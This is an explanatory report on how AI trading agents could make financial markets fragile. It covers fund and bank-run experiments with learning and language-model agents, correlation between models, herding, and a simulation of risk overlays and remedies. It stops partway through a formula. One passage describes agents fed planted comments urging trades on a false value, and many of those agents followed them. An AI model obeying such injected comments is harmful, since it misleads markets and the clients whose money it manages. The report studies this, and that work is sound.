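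Even a buyer without debt or nervous clients must consider how long the recovery will take. An asset bought at 90 that pays 100 after three years earns about 3.6 per cent a year, which may be less than the buyer could earn elsewhere. A buyer who expects more forced selling also has reason to wait for a lower price, which leaves the market with less support now.

Crashes end when buyers with enough money arrive. In Aymanns and colleagues' model, the fund without debt stops each crash by buying more as the price falls. Danielsson argues that regulation can prevent prudent banks from buying during a crash, and that only central banks can halt the fire sales. This argument fits the Treasury market in March 2020, but not the share market in May 2010, where private buyers returned within half an hour.

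## Do AI investors run when they would do better to stay?

Some AI investors run when they would do better to stay. Anand and colleagues used software agents in place of the 30 active investors in the mutual fund described earlier. Agents that learned by trial and error left even funds so strong that staying paid more on average whatever the other investors did. Agents built on a large language model stayed with strong funds but disagreed about middling ones. In a later experiment with newer language models and a game of several rounds, most of the simulated banks failed.

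### How the experiment worked

Anand and colleagues kept the fund's terms the same as before and tried 25 values of θ, the fund's strength, between 0.4 and 1. They ran the game both with guaranteed returns and with default risk, where the investments return 2 with probability θ and nothing otherwise. The difference should not matter to risk-neutral investors.

The Q-learning agents began with no knowledge of the payoffs. In each of 500,000 episodes, every agent observed θ, chose to redeem or stay, and received its own payoff as its reward. An episode ends after one decision, so the learning formula given earlier loses its term for future rewards. With a learning rate of 0.1, it becomes

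new estimate = 0.9 × old estimate + 0.1 × payoff

An agent updates only its estimate for the action it has just taken. At first it chooses at random, to explore, but the chance of a random choice shrinks a little every episode, to 37 per cent after 100,000 episodes and less than 1 per cent by the end. Anand and colleagues repeated the whole training 25 times.

The LLM agents ran on DeepSeek's R1-0528, a 2025 model whose written reasoning researchers can read in full. Each of the 30 investors was a separate call to the model with the same prompt, which gave the payoff formula, the value of θ and the goal of maximising the investor's return. The team chose the setting that makes the model's answers least random and ran three rounds.

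Without default risk, everyone in both groups redeemed when θ was below 0.5 and stayed when it was above 0.77, as theory predicts. In between, where either outcome is possible, the Q-learning agents all redeemed below 0.558 and all stayed above it. That is the best cutoff for an investor who expects each of the others to have a 50% chance of redeeming, probably because the agents do choose at random early in training, when they form their first estimates. The cutoff is slightly lower than the 0.572 that theory gives for investors with private information, so on this evidence alone the Q-learning agents seem no more prone to panic than the investors in the model.

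### How defaults teach an agent to leave

Default risk changed this. If a fund's θ is 0.8 and nobody else leaves, staying pays 2 four times in five and nothing otherwise, an average of 1.6. If all 29 other investors leave, the fund's forced sales reduce the average to about 1.05. Staying therefore pays more on average than the guaranteed 1 from redeeming, whatever the others do.

Suppose the others all stay and an agent has correctly learned that staying is worth 1.6. One default lowers its estimate to 1.44, a second to 1.30, and a fifth in a row to 0.94, which is below 1, so the agent redeems. The chance that any given five decisions all end in default is 1 in 3,125, but an agent that meets this fund 20,000 times should expect that to happen several times.

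An agent that overestimates the value of staying will stay, see the true payoffs and correct its mistake, but one that underestimates it will redeem, receive 1 every time and learn nothing more about staying. It can then correct its estimate only by staying at random, which it does about once in 300 decisions by the end of training. This is the hot stove effect, named after Mark Twain's remark that a cat burned by a hot stove will avoid cold ones too. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, used it to explain why people and organisations can seem risk-averse when they have merely learned from experience.

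The mistake is harder to undo when the other agents have left too. If they have all stayed, one successful experiment pays 2 and raises the agent's estimate from 0.94 to 1.05, which is enough to bring it back. If they have all left, a success pays only 1.31 and raises the estimate to 0.98, so the agent keeps redeeming. Even if the agent returned with the right estimate for that situation, 1.05, it would leave again after a single default.

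In the experiment, the switch from full redemption to none came at a θ of about 0.85. In a full run at a θ of 0.8, the 50 investors, including the passive ones, receive an average of 1 instead of 1.6. Anand and colleagues call this a "lose-lose" outcome, unlike the collusion that similar algorithms have learned in other experiments, which profits the agents.

The agents were rewarded only for their payoff and were not told to avoid losses. An investor pursuing that payoff correctly would have stayed. The agents became cautious because of the experience they collected. At θ = 0.8 they first learned to stay and began redeeming only after further training, so a test partway through could have missed the problem.

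The effect can occur without other investors. In *Risk Preferences of Learning Algorithms*, Haupt and Narayanan (2022) studied a single agent that chooses between a sure payoff of 0 and a gamble that pays 1 or −1 with equal chance. The agent usually picks the option with the higher average payoff so far and sometimes explores by picking at random. They proved that if exploration fades slowly enough, the probability that the agent picks the sure payoff approaches 1, even though the two options are worth the same on average. When the gamble is worth more on average, the bias toward the sure payoff is temporary in their setting.

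In the fund experiment, by contrast, the bias grew with training, probably for two reasons. First, Haupt and Narayanan's agent averages all its past payoffs, so its estimates settle down, whereas the fund investors use a fixed learning rate of 0.1, which lets a few recent defaults outweigh thousands of earlier successes. Second, Haupt and Narayanan's agent never stops exploring, while the fund investors' exploration fades so fast that each makes only about 100,000 random choices, more than nine-tenths of them in the first half of training. Haupt and Narayanan also describe two corrections that remove the bias in their setting, which are relevant to the design of training objectives.

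### What makes the learned caution stronger or weaker

Redeeming was always safe in the main experiment, but the agents became even more eager to leave when Anand and colleagues made it risky. In this version all the investors were active, so the fund could run out of money after paying the first 80 per cent of them. The switch moved from about 0.85 to about 0.95. When a fund runs out, investors who stayed are certain to get nothing, while most of those who redeemed still get paid, so the risk lowered the agents' estimates for staying more than their estimates for redeeming.

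Smaller losses had the opposite effect. In another test, investors who stayed through a default recovered part of their money, and a lower payoff in good times kept the average return unchanged. When they recovered 0.75, the θ at which the agents switched fell by about 0.2, to below 0.77, and they no longer left funds where staying was best whatever the others did. At θ = 0.8, staying would now pay either 1.81 or 0.75, so it would take twelve defaults in a row, instead of five, to push a correct estimate of 1.6 below 1. The size of the occasional bad result drives these agents away, even when the average return is just as good.

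Slower learning delayed the problem. With a learning rate of 0.01, it would take 47 defaults in a row to push the estimate from 1.6 to below 1. In the experiment at θ = 0.8, agents with high learning rates switched to redeeming early, while the slowest learners were still staying when training ended. Anand and colleagues think the slowest learners would have left eventually. But Denrell and March point out that slow learners also persist longer with choices that really are bad. In a fund, they would be late to leave when the investments had weakened.

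If the agents had kept exploring, good results could have corrected their estimates, but Anand and colleagues considered this unrealistic because experiments cost money. The bias may appear even if agents don't stop exploring completely. Denrell's *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* extends the theory to learners that still try an option they think is worse, but less often.

How far this applies to real trading software depends on what the software can observe. A Q-learning agent that redeems never learns what it would have earned by staying, but a real investor often can, because many funds publish their prices. Training an agent on the payoffs of both choices would remove the cause of the bias. Nobody can look up how the fund would have done if the agents that left had stayed, though, because their sales changed the result. The agents in the experiment were also very simple,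 with a table of estimates and no model of one another, and the collusion research described earlier found that more capable learners can behave quite differently.

### Identical language models that disagree

Default risk made almost no difference to the LLM agents. They worked out the average payoff and acted on it, as a risk-neutral investor would. Anand and colleagues checked this by extracting a break-even number from each agent's written reasoning, which is the number of departures at which staying and redeeming would pay the same. The agents' average was 20.0 at θ = 0.6, where the correct answer is 20, and 13.6 at θ = 0.55, where it is 13.3.

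The agents agreed on the payoffs but not on what the other investors would do. In the middle region, some redeemed and others stayed, even though all had the same prompt and the same underlying model. At θ = 0.55, agents stayed if they expected the others to settle on the better outcome. They redeemed if they expected the others to play safe, gave each investor an even chance of leaving, or considered only the worst case. Each decision follows from the agent's assumption. For example, if about half of the others leave, staying pays 0.99, slightly less than redeeming. The prompt gave no reason to prefer one assumption to another, so tiny numerical differences between calls to the model were enough to lead agents to different assumptions.

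Anand and colleagues argue that this disagreement shows the model was reasoning about the game and not reciting a known solution. This is weak evidence, because textbooks analyse such games in several ways, and a model that recited different analyses would also produce such disagreement. The description of the agents' beliefs also calls for some caution, because a second language model sorted the reasoning texts into categories supplied by the researchers, and a model's written reasoning does not always show what produced its answer.

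The wording of the prompt also affected the agents' choices. When the team removed all mention of funds and investors and called the choices Action A and Action B, fewer agents chose the equivalent of redeeming. A plain-language version without equations gave about the same results as the original. Anand and colleagues suggest that training on human feedback makes language models more risk-averse and that financial language strengthens this tendency. That does not fit easily with their finding that a real chance of losing everything left the agents' behaviour unchanged. Financial language might instead make the agents expect other investors to be nervous. This would fit the data better, since agents given the abstract prompt were more optimistic about what the others would do.

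### Private signals bring agreement, which can make a run larger

The disagreement disappeared when each LLM agent received a private estimate of θ instead of its exact value. All 30 agents reasoned that the others would redeem if their estimates fell below a cutoff, and each worked out that cutoff for itself. Some agents mentioned the theory of global games in their reasoning, so the model may well have been applying a solution from its training data here.

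In one round at θ = 0.55, with errors of up to 0.05 in the estimates, 14 investors stayed and 16 redeemed. They reasoned in essentially the same way but split because their estimates differed. In theory, about 22 would redeem on average. Fewer did in this round, but across all values of θ the agents followed the theory closely.

Anand and colleagues present private signals as a possible remedy for the agents' poor coordination. The signals make the agents more predictable, but the agents can still run. When the signals' errors are at most 0.01, theory predicts that all 30 agents redeem at θ = 0.55, and the LLM agents switched just as sharply around the cutoff. At this θ, the 50 investors receive 55 in total if nobody redeems, 49 if 16 redeem and 43.75 if all 30 do. Disagreement therefore limits the loss below the cutoff, and better coordination roughly doubles it, from 6 to 11.25.

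The Q-learning agents also followed the theory when their signals were precise and there was no default risk. With less precise signals, they redeemed more than the theory predicts. When an agent with a low estimate leaves, those who stay receive a lower payoff, so they learn that staying is worth less. But the differences between the agents' signals kept them from all leaving together, and partial redemptions continued until the end of training.

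### When more liquid assets help

Anand and colleagues also varied the liquidation cost, from 0.05 to 0.35, to test whether panic becomes rarer when a fund can sell its assets at a lower cost. They measured fragility as the average share of investors who redeem when θ is above 0.5, where all redemptions are wasteful. With precise signals and values of θ spread evenly up to 1, the predicted share rises from about 3 per cent at the lowest cost to about 21 per cent at the highest. The LLM agents' results closely matched this predicted rise.

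The Q-learning agents did so only when signals were precise and there was no default risk. With default risk and precise signals, they redeemed at almost every value of θ, so the liquidation cost hardly mattered. A regulator who required such a fund to hold more liquid assets would reduce the damage from each redemption but barely reduce their number. When signals were less precise, fragility rose with the liquidation cost, from a level already above the theoretical one.

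### Newer models in a longer game

The fund game has only one decision, so no agent sees another leave. *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents* (Fu, Xu and Ren, 2026) tested seven newer models in games where agents see the previous round's withdrawals before they choose again. In the bank game, 15 depositors choose whether to withdraw in each of up to twelve rounds. A depositor who withdraws gets back 1 for each unit deposited, and one who stays to the end gets 1.114 if the bank survives. The bank holds little cash and must sell long-term assets at a discount to pay depositors who leave. It becomes insolvent once about 8.5 of its 15 units of deposits have been withdrawn.

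In a second game, eight creditors decide whether to renew their loans to a borrower. In a third, which the table includes for comparison, backers decide whether to pledge money to a project that refunds them if it fails to launch. Each model played every game five times, with copies of itself in all the roles.

| Model | Banks that survived | Borrowers that repaid | Projects that launched |
|---|---|---|---|
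| GPT-5.6 sol | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| GPT-5.6 terra | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Qwen 3.8 Flash | 1 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| MiniMax M3 | 2 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

Seventy-seven per cent of the banks and 83 per cent of the borrowers failed, although all of them could have paid in full if nobody had left early. Of the 29 borrowers that failed, 26 failed before their first assets matured. Projects did better, probably because a backer who waits does no lasting damage, whereas each early withdrawal from a bank destroys some of the bank's value.

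These results are closer to the LLM results in the fund game than they first appear. Fu and colleagues' bank can survive the loss of about 57 per cent of its deposits and pays patient depositors 11 per cent extra. In the fund game, that corresponds roughly to a θ between 0.55 and 0.6, where the DeepSeek agents also disagreed and some redeemed. A one-round game ends after such a partial run, but in the bank game the depositors who stayed see that others have left and must choose again with a weaker bank.

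The choice of model matters too. Anand and colleagues tested only a DeepSeek model, and in the bank game a newer DeepSeek model was the only one whose banks always survived. LLM agents built on another company's model might have looked less calm. But the newer DeepSeek model failed in all five loan games, so a good result in one kind of run is weak evidence about another. It was also the only model that Fu and colleagues deliberately set to a low level of reasoning, because it often failed to finish at its usual level. The lower setting may have affected its choices.

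The way the bank game handled withdrawals made failure more likely. In every round, each agent reported a probability of withdrawing, and the software used it to decide at random whether the agent withdrew. If every depositor reported a steady 7 per cent, about 58 per cent of the deposits would be gone after twelve rounds, slightly more than the bank can survive. Hesitation that would have done little harm in a one-round game could therefore start a run. This cannot explain the whole result, since the average reported probability rose towards 53 per cent as the banks weakened. But the software also treated an unreadable answer as a zero chance of withdrawing, which could only have helped the banks.

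The prompts also differed from those in the fund game. Fu and colleagues asked each model to simulate a depositor's behaviour and gave it no explicit goal, so some models may have imitated what they had read about frightened people. The prompt did not tell agents to avoid losses, but it did include the reminder that "heavy redemptions in previous rounds may indicate elevated risk".

A stronger bank helped only a little. Fu and colleagues gave four of the models a bank with more cash and better investments, which by the same accounting could have survived losing about 11.5 of its 15 units. It survived only 3 of 20 games. Each model played only five games in each setting, so small differences between models mean little, but the overall failure rate is too high to be due to chance.

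### Language models as stand-ins for people

Other researchers use language models to imitate human depositors, not to study how AI investors would behave. In *Social Contagion and Bank Runs*, Rajan and Ruaño (2026) simulated Silicon Valley Bank, First Republic and a safer regional bank, with 50 depositors each. They used GPT-4.1-mini, an older and smaller model, and gave each depositor a risk tolerance, an insured or uninsured account, and social media posts from other depositors. In the only full run they report with the language model, the first two banks failed and the regional bank lost 6 per cent of its deposits. This matches the order of events in 2023, but Rajan and Ruaño had scripted much of the stress on the first two banks.

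About 81 per cent of simulated uninsured depositors withdrew, compared with 34.5 per cent of insured ones. These figures probably count depositors who asked to withdraw at some point, because no bank paid out more than 40 per cent of its deposits. Uninsured depositors should be expected to withdraw more, but the simulated insured depositors were more likely to withdraw than real ones. In the FDIC's study of the 2023 runs, fully insured depositors generally stayed.

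Rajan and Ruaño compared the model's choices with those of people in a laboratory bank-run game. Like people, the model moved towards the safer bank as the danger rose, but its choices varied less. When the researchers replaced the language model with a simple scoring formula, distress still began to spread widely from bank to bank at about the same point. The spread therefore seems to depend mainly on the links between depositors. First Republic failed in 20 per cent of simulations when the only link was customers shared between banks, in 5 per cent when the only link was a social network among depositors, and in 65 per cent when there were both.

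*Bank Run, Interrupted*, by Sophia Kazinnik, one of the researchers behind the fund experiment, also uses a language model in place of people. Its simulated depositors read a viral post that spreads panic and then receive different messages from their bank. The study tests which messages calm people, so it offers little evidence about software that manages money for its own users.

### The effect of telling an agent to avoid losses

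None of these experiments told an LLM agent to limit its losses, although a cautious client might well do so. Rajan and Ruaño came closest, by giving some of their depositors a low tolerance for risk. The fund game shows how much such an instruction could matter. Suppose an agent counts every unit of loss twice, treats anything below the 1 it could have had by redeeming as a loss, and faces the version with default risk. If nobody else leaves, staying offers a gain of 1 with probability θ and a loss of 1 otherwise, so the agent stays only if

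θ > 2 × (1 − θ), which means θ > 0.667

A risk-neutral investor would stay at anything above 0.5. If all the agents are loss-averse in this way and have precise private signals, the cutoff for a run rises from 0.572 to about 0.73. A fund with θ at 0.7 would pay an average of 1.4 if everyone stayed, but these agents would all run, even though they followed their instructions exactly.

The Q-learning agents kept redeeming up to a θ of about 0.85, higher than the LLM agents that had been told to avoid losses, even though they had no such instruction. A supervisor could find that instruction by reading an LLM agent's prompt, but could not detect the Q-learning agents' learned caution by reading their reward.

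## Do agents sell together because they share a model or because they share a safety rule?

Both causes were at work in August 2007, when many quantitative hedge funds lost heavily over three days, although the American stock market as a whole moved little. These funds used statistical models to choose shares. They bought shares that their models rated as cheap and sold short those rated as expensive, borrowing and selling them in the hope of buying them back for less. Amir Khandani and Andrew Lo, in a study that Kohli cites, suggested that one or more large funds had closed their positions in a hurry and that funds with similar positions then cut theirs.

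Suppose a fund owns £100 of share A, has sold short £100 of share B and has £20 of equity. Another fund with the same positions closes them by selling A and buying back B, so A falls by 2 per cent and B rises by 2 per cent. The first fund loses £4, a fifth of its equity, even though the average of the two prices has not changed. If that loss breaches a limit set by the fund or its lender, the fund must close its positions too, which causes a loss at the next fund that holds them.

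One fund's exit would have cost the others little if their models had picked different shares. Without limits, the funds could also have waited for prices to rebound, which happened at the end of the week. But funds with similar models probably had similar limits too, so we can't tell from their losses whether the models or the limits mattered more.

AI agents built on the same language model may form the same opinion of a stock. Agents with the same risk overlay, an automatic rule that cuts exposure when volatility or losses rise, may sell together even if their opinions differ. More AI providers might make opinions more varied, but addressing a shared overlay requires changing the rules themselves.

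### The case that shared models are the danger

Lo is also one of the researchers behind a 2026 study of LLM traders. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, split each agent's trade into two parts. One part responds to the gap between an asset's price and its true value, and pushes the price towards that value. The remainder covers everything else, such as a reaction to a recent trend or a habit from training. Unrelated remainders cancel out when many agents trade, but correlated ones do not:

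variance of the average remainder = (1 − ρ) × σ² ÷ N + ρ × σ²

N is the number of agents, σ² is the variance of one agent's remainder, and ρ is the average correlation between agents. The first term shrinks as N grows, but the second does not depend on N.

To measure ρ, Ross and colleagues gave seven language models 64 trading scenarios that varied the price gap, recent trend, volatility and analysts' views. They averaged five answers from each model to each scenario. The variance of one model's remainder was 0.021, of which 0.010 would remain however many models were averaged, so ρ was about 0.48. Averaging ten models would reduce the variance to about 0.011, and averaging a thousand would reduce it to 0.010. Averaging across models can therefore reduce the typical size of the remainder by at most about 31 per cent.

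The correlation was higher between models that scored better on general ability tests. Whether two models came from the same company made no significant difference, so agents in a market that used several companies' models could still tend to make similar decisions.

The link with ability is less certain than the correlation itself, because it rests on 21 pairs drawn from only seven models, with each model appearing in six pairs. Weaker models may also give more erratic answers, which would lower their correlation even if they had the same underlying tendencies. The remainder is not always a mistake, since two good models may have good reason to react alike to an analyst's view. Sharing a model also does not guarantee the same decision. In the fund experiment described earlier, some copies of one model with the same prompt chose to redeem and others did not.

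Ross and colleagues then put LLM agents into a simulated market with one asset. Its true value started at 100, jumped to 120 a third of the way through and dropped to 90 after two thirds. The other traders bought and sold at random. As LLM agents replaced them, the price stayed closer to the true value. When all the traders were LLM agents, the average error was 1.33 with Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, 1.69 with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 2.10 with Claude Sonnet 4.6. The error was smaller for models that traded more strongly on the gap between the price and the true value, and Sonnet was the most cautious trader.

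The benefit reversed when the shared information was wrong. In another set of runs, every agent received eight comments in each round, all saying that the displayed value was 25 to 30 per cent too high and telling agents to trade on a lower estimate. An agent that believed them would take a displayed value of 120 to mean a true value between 92 and 96, so it would sell at a price of 100 even though the asset was worth 120. In markets with only LLM agents, the average error was five to seven times as large as in markets with only random traders. The share of orders that pushed the price in the right direction fell from 100 per cent to 68 per cent for Gemini, 54 per cent for Haiku and 42 per cent for Sonnet.

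These runs partly test whether the agents follow instructions, since the comments included one. Each market contained only one family of models, so the runs cannot show whether a mix of families would have done better. The market maker always kept the same spread, so nobody withdrew liquidity.

Even in this study, the agents shared limits. They began with the same cash and holdings, so they ran out of cash or shares at similar times. Ross and colleagues say this would be the main source of correlation left in their market if the agents came from different model families.

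Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, argue mathematically against relying on one model. Suppose each of 100 agents has a 1 per cent chance of making a harmful sale on a given day. If the chances are independent, about one agent makes such a sale on an average day, and more than five do on fewer than one day in a thousand. If the sales are caused by a flaw in a model all the agents share, no agent makes a harmful sale on 99 days out of 100, and all of them do on the other day. The average is the same in both cases, but adding agents makes only the independent case safer.

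Nagaraj and Lee, both of the Federal Reserve System, add that agents that defer to one another more under stress can become correlated even if they share no flaw. They conclude that monitoring cannot remove the shared risk and that authorities must limit dependence on any single model beforehand. Their numbers are illustrative, so the theory does not show how large the risk is in practice.

### Agents that notice the same things

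Two agents can make different forecasts and still overlook the same risk. *Representation Homogeneity and Systemic Instability in AI-Dominated Financial Markets* (Qiu and Han, 2026) models an agent that first turns market data into a set of features, called its representation, and then weights those features to produce a forecast. Suppose two agents both summarise the market by its recent trend and its trading volume. One may expect a rise to continue while the other expects it to reverse, but neither will notice if lenders start to raise margin requirements, because their features don't include them.

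Qiu and Han relate the two kinds of similarity through an inequality:

difference in forecasts ≤ C₁ × difference in weights + C₂ × difference in representations

C₁ and C₂ are constants. As two agents' representations become more alike, the maximum possible disagreement between them shrinks. But the inequality gives only an upper limit. Agents with identical features and opposite weights can disagree as strongly in a crash as on a calm day, so similar representations alone do not mean that everyone will sell.

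Qiu and Han hypothesize that agents with similar representations tend to trade in the same direction, which produces smooth trends and low measured volatility. Each agent would then take a larger position. When a shock arrived, volatility would jump and they would all cut back. Qiu and Han expect this danger to rise sharply once the average difference between representations drops below some critical level, which agents could reach well before they became identical.

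The sudden selling in this account also depends on a shared safety rule. All the agents size their positions with the same estimate of volatility. If that estimate doubled and there were no trading costs, an agent would cut its position to a quarter even if its forecast stayed the same. Qiu and Han propose isolating the effect of representations by comparing two groups of agents. In calm markets, forecasts would vary by the same amount within each group, but representations would be more similar in one group than in the other. If the group with more similar representations sold together more in a crash, that would support their theory.

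Agents may also think alike because they read the same documents. Song's *Information Homogenization Induces Herding in Retrieval-Augmented LLM Agent Markets* studies agents that look up information before they decide, and links herding to overlap in what they retrieve. Agents built on different models could herd for this reason too.

Evidence from real funds is harder to interpret. *Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk* (Meng and Chen, 2026) uses the quarterly filings of 10,957 American investment managers from 2013 to 2024. Meng and Chen reasoned that if shared signals drive AI investors, their returns should be similarly spread out in calm and stressed markets. If differences in borrowing matter more, the spread should widen under stress as investors sell at different speeds. Under stress, the spread was 1.41 times as wide as in calm markets among human investors and 1.08 times as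 wide among AI investors, and the increase among AI investors was not statistically significant.

Meng and Chen take this as support for shared signals, but acknowledge that the test is weak because the data are quarterly and include few crises. Their interpretation also leaves out a third possibility, that AI investors all have the same safety rule. They would then sell at the same speed, and the spread would again stay about the same. Their estimate that AI makes extreme losses 18 to 54 per cent larger has a similar weakness, because they inferred the share of AI investors from how far funds' holdings had converged.

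### Do language models follow the crowd?

Agents can make correlated trades without imitating each other, and in at least one experiment LLM agents imitated others less than people did. Hansen and Lee (2025), in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, a Federal Reserve working paper, used LLM agents to repeat a 2009 experiment on 32 finance professionals in London. An asset is worth either 0 or 100. Each trader receives a private signal that is right 70 per cent of the time, sees what earlier traders did, and chooses whether to buy, sell or do nothing. A trader herds by following the majority regardless of the private signal.

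Four language models played the game in place of the professionals: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and Nova Pro. In one version, the price fully reflects earlier trades and herding is never profitable. The LLM agents bought on good signals and sold on bad ones in 61 per cent of decisions, compared with 46 per cent for the professionals. In the other version, the price adjusts too slowly and herding is sometimes profitable. There, the LLM agents never herded, and they followed their signals in 97 per cent of decisions, compared with 51 per cent for the professionals.

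The averages hide large differences between models. In the version where herding is never profitable, Llama 3 followed its signals in 98 per cent of decisions, but Claude 3.5 and Nova Pro did so in less than 40 per cent, below the human figure. Both often chose not to trade on one of the two signals.

The LLM agents avoided following the crowd largely because they overlooked the information in earlier trades. In one case, four earlier traders had bought, one had sold and one had done nothing, and the price was 62. An agent with a bad signal should have valued the asset at 83, because the four purchases were stronger evidence than its own signal. Claude 3.7 used only its signal, valued the asset at 30 and chose to sell.

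A trading firm would probably correct this resistance to herding. In a later draft of *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, Hansen and Lee (2026) told the agents when herding would be profitable. The agents then herded in 47 per cent of decisions, and their average expected profit rose from 3.8 to 15 units of the game's currency. In simulations of 100 trades based on these choices, prices usually reached the true value sooner than with the original agents. But in a few runs, early wrong signals started a herd that pushed the price almost as far from the true value as it could go. Training an agent to earn more could therefore remove the resistance to herding that makes the original result reassuring.

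The colours of the signals also mattered. When red meant good news and green meant bad news, Claude 3.5 made the wrong choice every time, while Claude 3.7 behaved as before. Using different models would protect a market from this kind of mistake, since not all of them would necessarily make it.

Liu, in a discussion of *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, asked what would count as private information for an AI agent when almost everything it knows is public. This scarcity of private information limits what the experiment can show about markets. Suppose buying an asset is the right trade, and each of 100 agents receives its own signal about it. If 70 of the signals are right and 30 are wrong, 70 agents buy and 30 sell. If the agents all read the same report and trust it, all 100 make the same trade without copying each other. Hansen and Lee deliberately set aside the effects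 of a shared model, so their result does not contradict the correlation that Ross and colleagues measured.

Experiments on price bubbles have also produced mixed results. *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025) found that LLM traders relied more on an asset's underlying value than people did and varied less, so they did not reproduce large bubbles. *Machine Spirits* (2026) concluded that markets with LLM agents could behave in many different ways, which made bubbles hard to predict. It also concluded that agents seeking higher earnings might increase volatility.

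### A simulation that separates opinions from safety rules

Unlike these studies, Kohli's simulation of AI wealth management, published in October 2026, gives agents both a shared model and an explicit risk overlay and varies each separately. Each client has an agent that forms opinions about 20 large American shares, adjusts the client's portfolio, checks its risk and trades. The simulated returns come from 8,312 days of real returns between 1990 and 2022. In the main version, the agents manage 5 per cent of the market.

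Half the agents have a volatility target, which cuts the client's holdings when recent price swings exceed a set level. Three in ten have a drawdown rule, which halves the holdings once the portfolio is 15 per cent below its peak. Every agent checks its risk daily and trades immediately. Clients also talk to their agents more often after large market moves, which leads to more trading.

Kohli based the providers' market shares on worldwide chatbot use in September 2026, when one provider had 80.5 per cent. At those shares, two agents chosen at random use the same provider with a probability of 0.66. Their opinions then have a correlation of 0.6, because clients' circumstances account for the rest. If the providers differ, the correlation is 0.6 × 0.48, or about 0.29, where 0.48 comes from the study by Ross and colleagues. The average over all pairs is

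0.66 × 0.6 + 0.34 × 0.29 = 0.49

The average opinion of a very large group of such agents varies as much as the average opinion of about two independent investors (1 ÷ 0.49). Even if no two agents shared a provider, that number would rise only to 3.5.

If shared opinions cause crashes, this market should be dangerous. Kohli's main measure of danger is based on how far the agents' own trading pushes the market down over five days. The measure, called the tail fall here, is the drop that only one such period in a hundred exceeds. The tail fall did not increase as providers became more concentrated, and if anything it was slightly smaller when opinions were more alike. It increased with adoption, from 0.62 per cent when agents managed 1 per cent of the market to 1.41 per cent when they managed 5 per cent and 2.16 per cent when they managed 15 per cent.

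The agents' speed and automatic rules mattered too. Kohli compared them with traditional automated advisers that held the same opinions but reviewed each client about once a month, on different days. The tail fall was 1.47 to 1.90 times as large with the AI agents, depending on how widely the agents were adopted, although the margin of error was wide.

The agents' opinions had little effect because they mostly moved money from one share to another. An agent that prefers share A to share B buys A and sells B, so the market as a whole hardly moves. A risk overlay makes the agent sell both, which pushes the whole market down.

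Shared opinions can even make the fall slightly smaller under Kohli's square-root rule for price impact. Suppose earlier trading has left buyers ahead by 4 units in A and sellers ahead by 4 in B. A's price has then risen by √4, or 2, and B's has fallen by the same amount. If an overlay now sells one unit of each, A drops from √4 to √3 and B from −√4 to −√5, an average fall of about 0.25. Without the earlier trading, the same sale would have lowered each price by 1. When Kohli made price impact proportional to the amount sold, this effect disappeared, but concentration still did not increase the tail fall.

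The result depends on what agents have opinions about. Kohli assumed that they mainly compare shares and that their opinions normally lead to small changes in a portfolio. Stronger opinions made no clear difference to the market-wide fall, but they increased the largest moves in individual shares. The result would not apply if many agents on one model decided to leave the stock market altogether.

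### When more providers help

Kohli also simulated such a case, in which a false report or a faulty data feed makes agents too pessimistic for five days. When the error affected only the largest provider, with about 80 per cent of the agents, the market fell by up to 1.05 per cent. The same error caused a fall of 0.67 per cent at a provider with 40 per cent of the agents, and 0.19 per cent at one of ten equal providers. The fall was therefore more than four fifths smaller with ten equal providers than with one dominant provider.

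Having ten providers with equal market shares did not help when the error reached all of them. The market fell by 1.28 per cent, compared with 1.22 per cent at today's market shares. A faulty news feed used by agents from different companies would cause this kind of error.

### Which remedies reduced the selling

Kohli tested several remedies on the same simulated returns and clients, so that chance differences between runs would not affect the comparison. The table gives margins of error in brackets. Client welfare is the clients' return after trading costs and an allowance for risk.

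| Remedy | Change in tail fall | Change in client welfare (percentage points a year) |
|---|---|---|
| Ten equal providers | 0% (±5) | +0.03 |
| More personal advice | +6% (±3) | +0.41 |
| Large random changes to each agent's opinions | +12% (±4) | −2.26 |
| Trades spread over five days | −24% (±6) | +0.40 |
| Varied overlay settings | −52% (±6) | −0.02 |
| Cap on joint trading | −35% (±4) | 0.00 |
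| Last three combined | −63% (±4) | +0.36 |

When the agents' combined trades pass 20 per cent of normal daily volume, the cap limits them to 10 per cent. Used alone, it restricted trading on about 15 per cent of days. Combined with slower trades and varied settings, it restricted trading on only 0.7 per cent of days. The remedies overlap, since the combined reduction would have been about 76 per cent if each had worked as well with the others as it did alone.

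The combination reduced the tail fall by 59 to 70 per cent under 14 alternative assumptions. Clients gained in some runs and lost in others, but none of these gains or losses was clearly different from zero. Kohli's evidence therefore supports the claim that the remedies cost clients little, but not the claim that they make clients better off.

The best remedy depended on the safety rule. When every agent had a volatility target, varied settings reduced the tail fall by 65 per cent and slower trading reduced it by 19 per cent. When every agent had a drawdown rule, slower trading reduced it by 34 per cent, while varied settings made no clear difference.

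Agents with volatility targets react mainly to price swings caused by news, which they all measure in the same way. An agent that sells more slowly does not change those swings, so the others still receive the same signal to sell. If agents have different targets or calculate average volatility over different periods, they sell different amounts at different times.

Drawdown rules already trigger at somewhat different points because clients hold different proportions of their portfolios in shares. A client with 90 per cent in shares reaches a 15 per cent loss when shares fall by about 17 per cent, while a client with 30 per cent in shares reaches it only when they fall by half. But each agent that reaches its limit sells half its holdings at once. If it spreads the sale over several days, new buyers have time to arrive, the price falls less and fewer other agents reach their limits.

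Kohli's simpler mathematical analysis had suggested the opposite, that slower sales make prices less volatile but leave the total loss unchanged. That analysis covered only agents' reactions to price moves caused by their own sales, and it assumed those moves were permanent. The full simulation added outside news and a gradual recovery in liquidity, which reversed the result.

Spreading trades over ten days reduced the tail fall by 36 per cent, but part of this reduction may come from Kohli's five-day measuring period, which contains only half of a ten-day sale. Under the square-root rule, half a sale causes about 71 per cent of the full price fall, so a longer measuring period would probably show a smaller benefit.

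### A warning index based on total trading

Kohli also combined the causes of the tail fall into a fragility index that a supervisor could calculate:

index = Y × σ × √s ÷ (1 − k)

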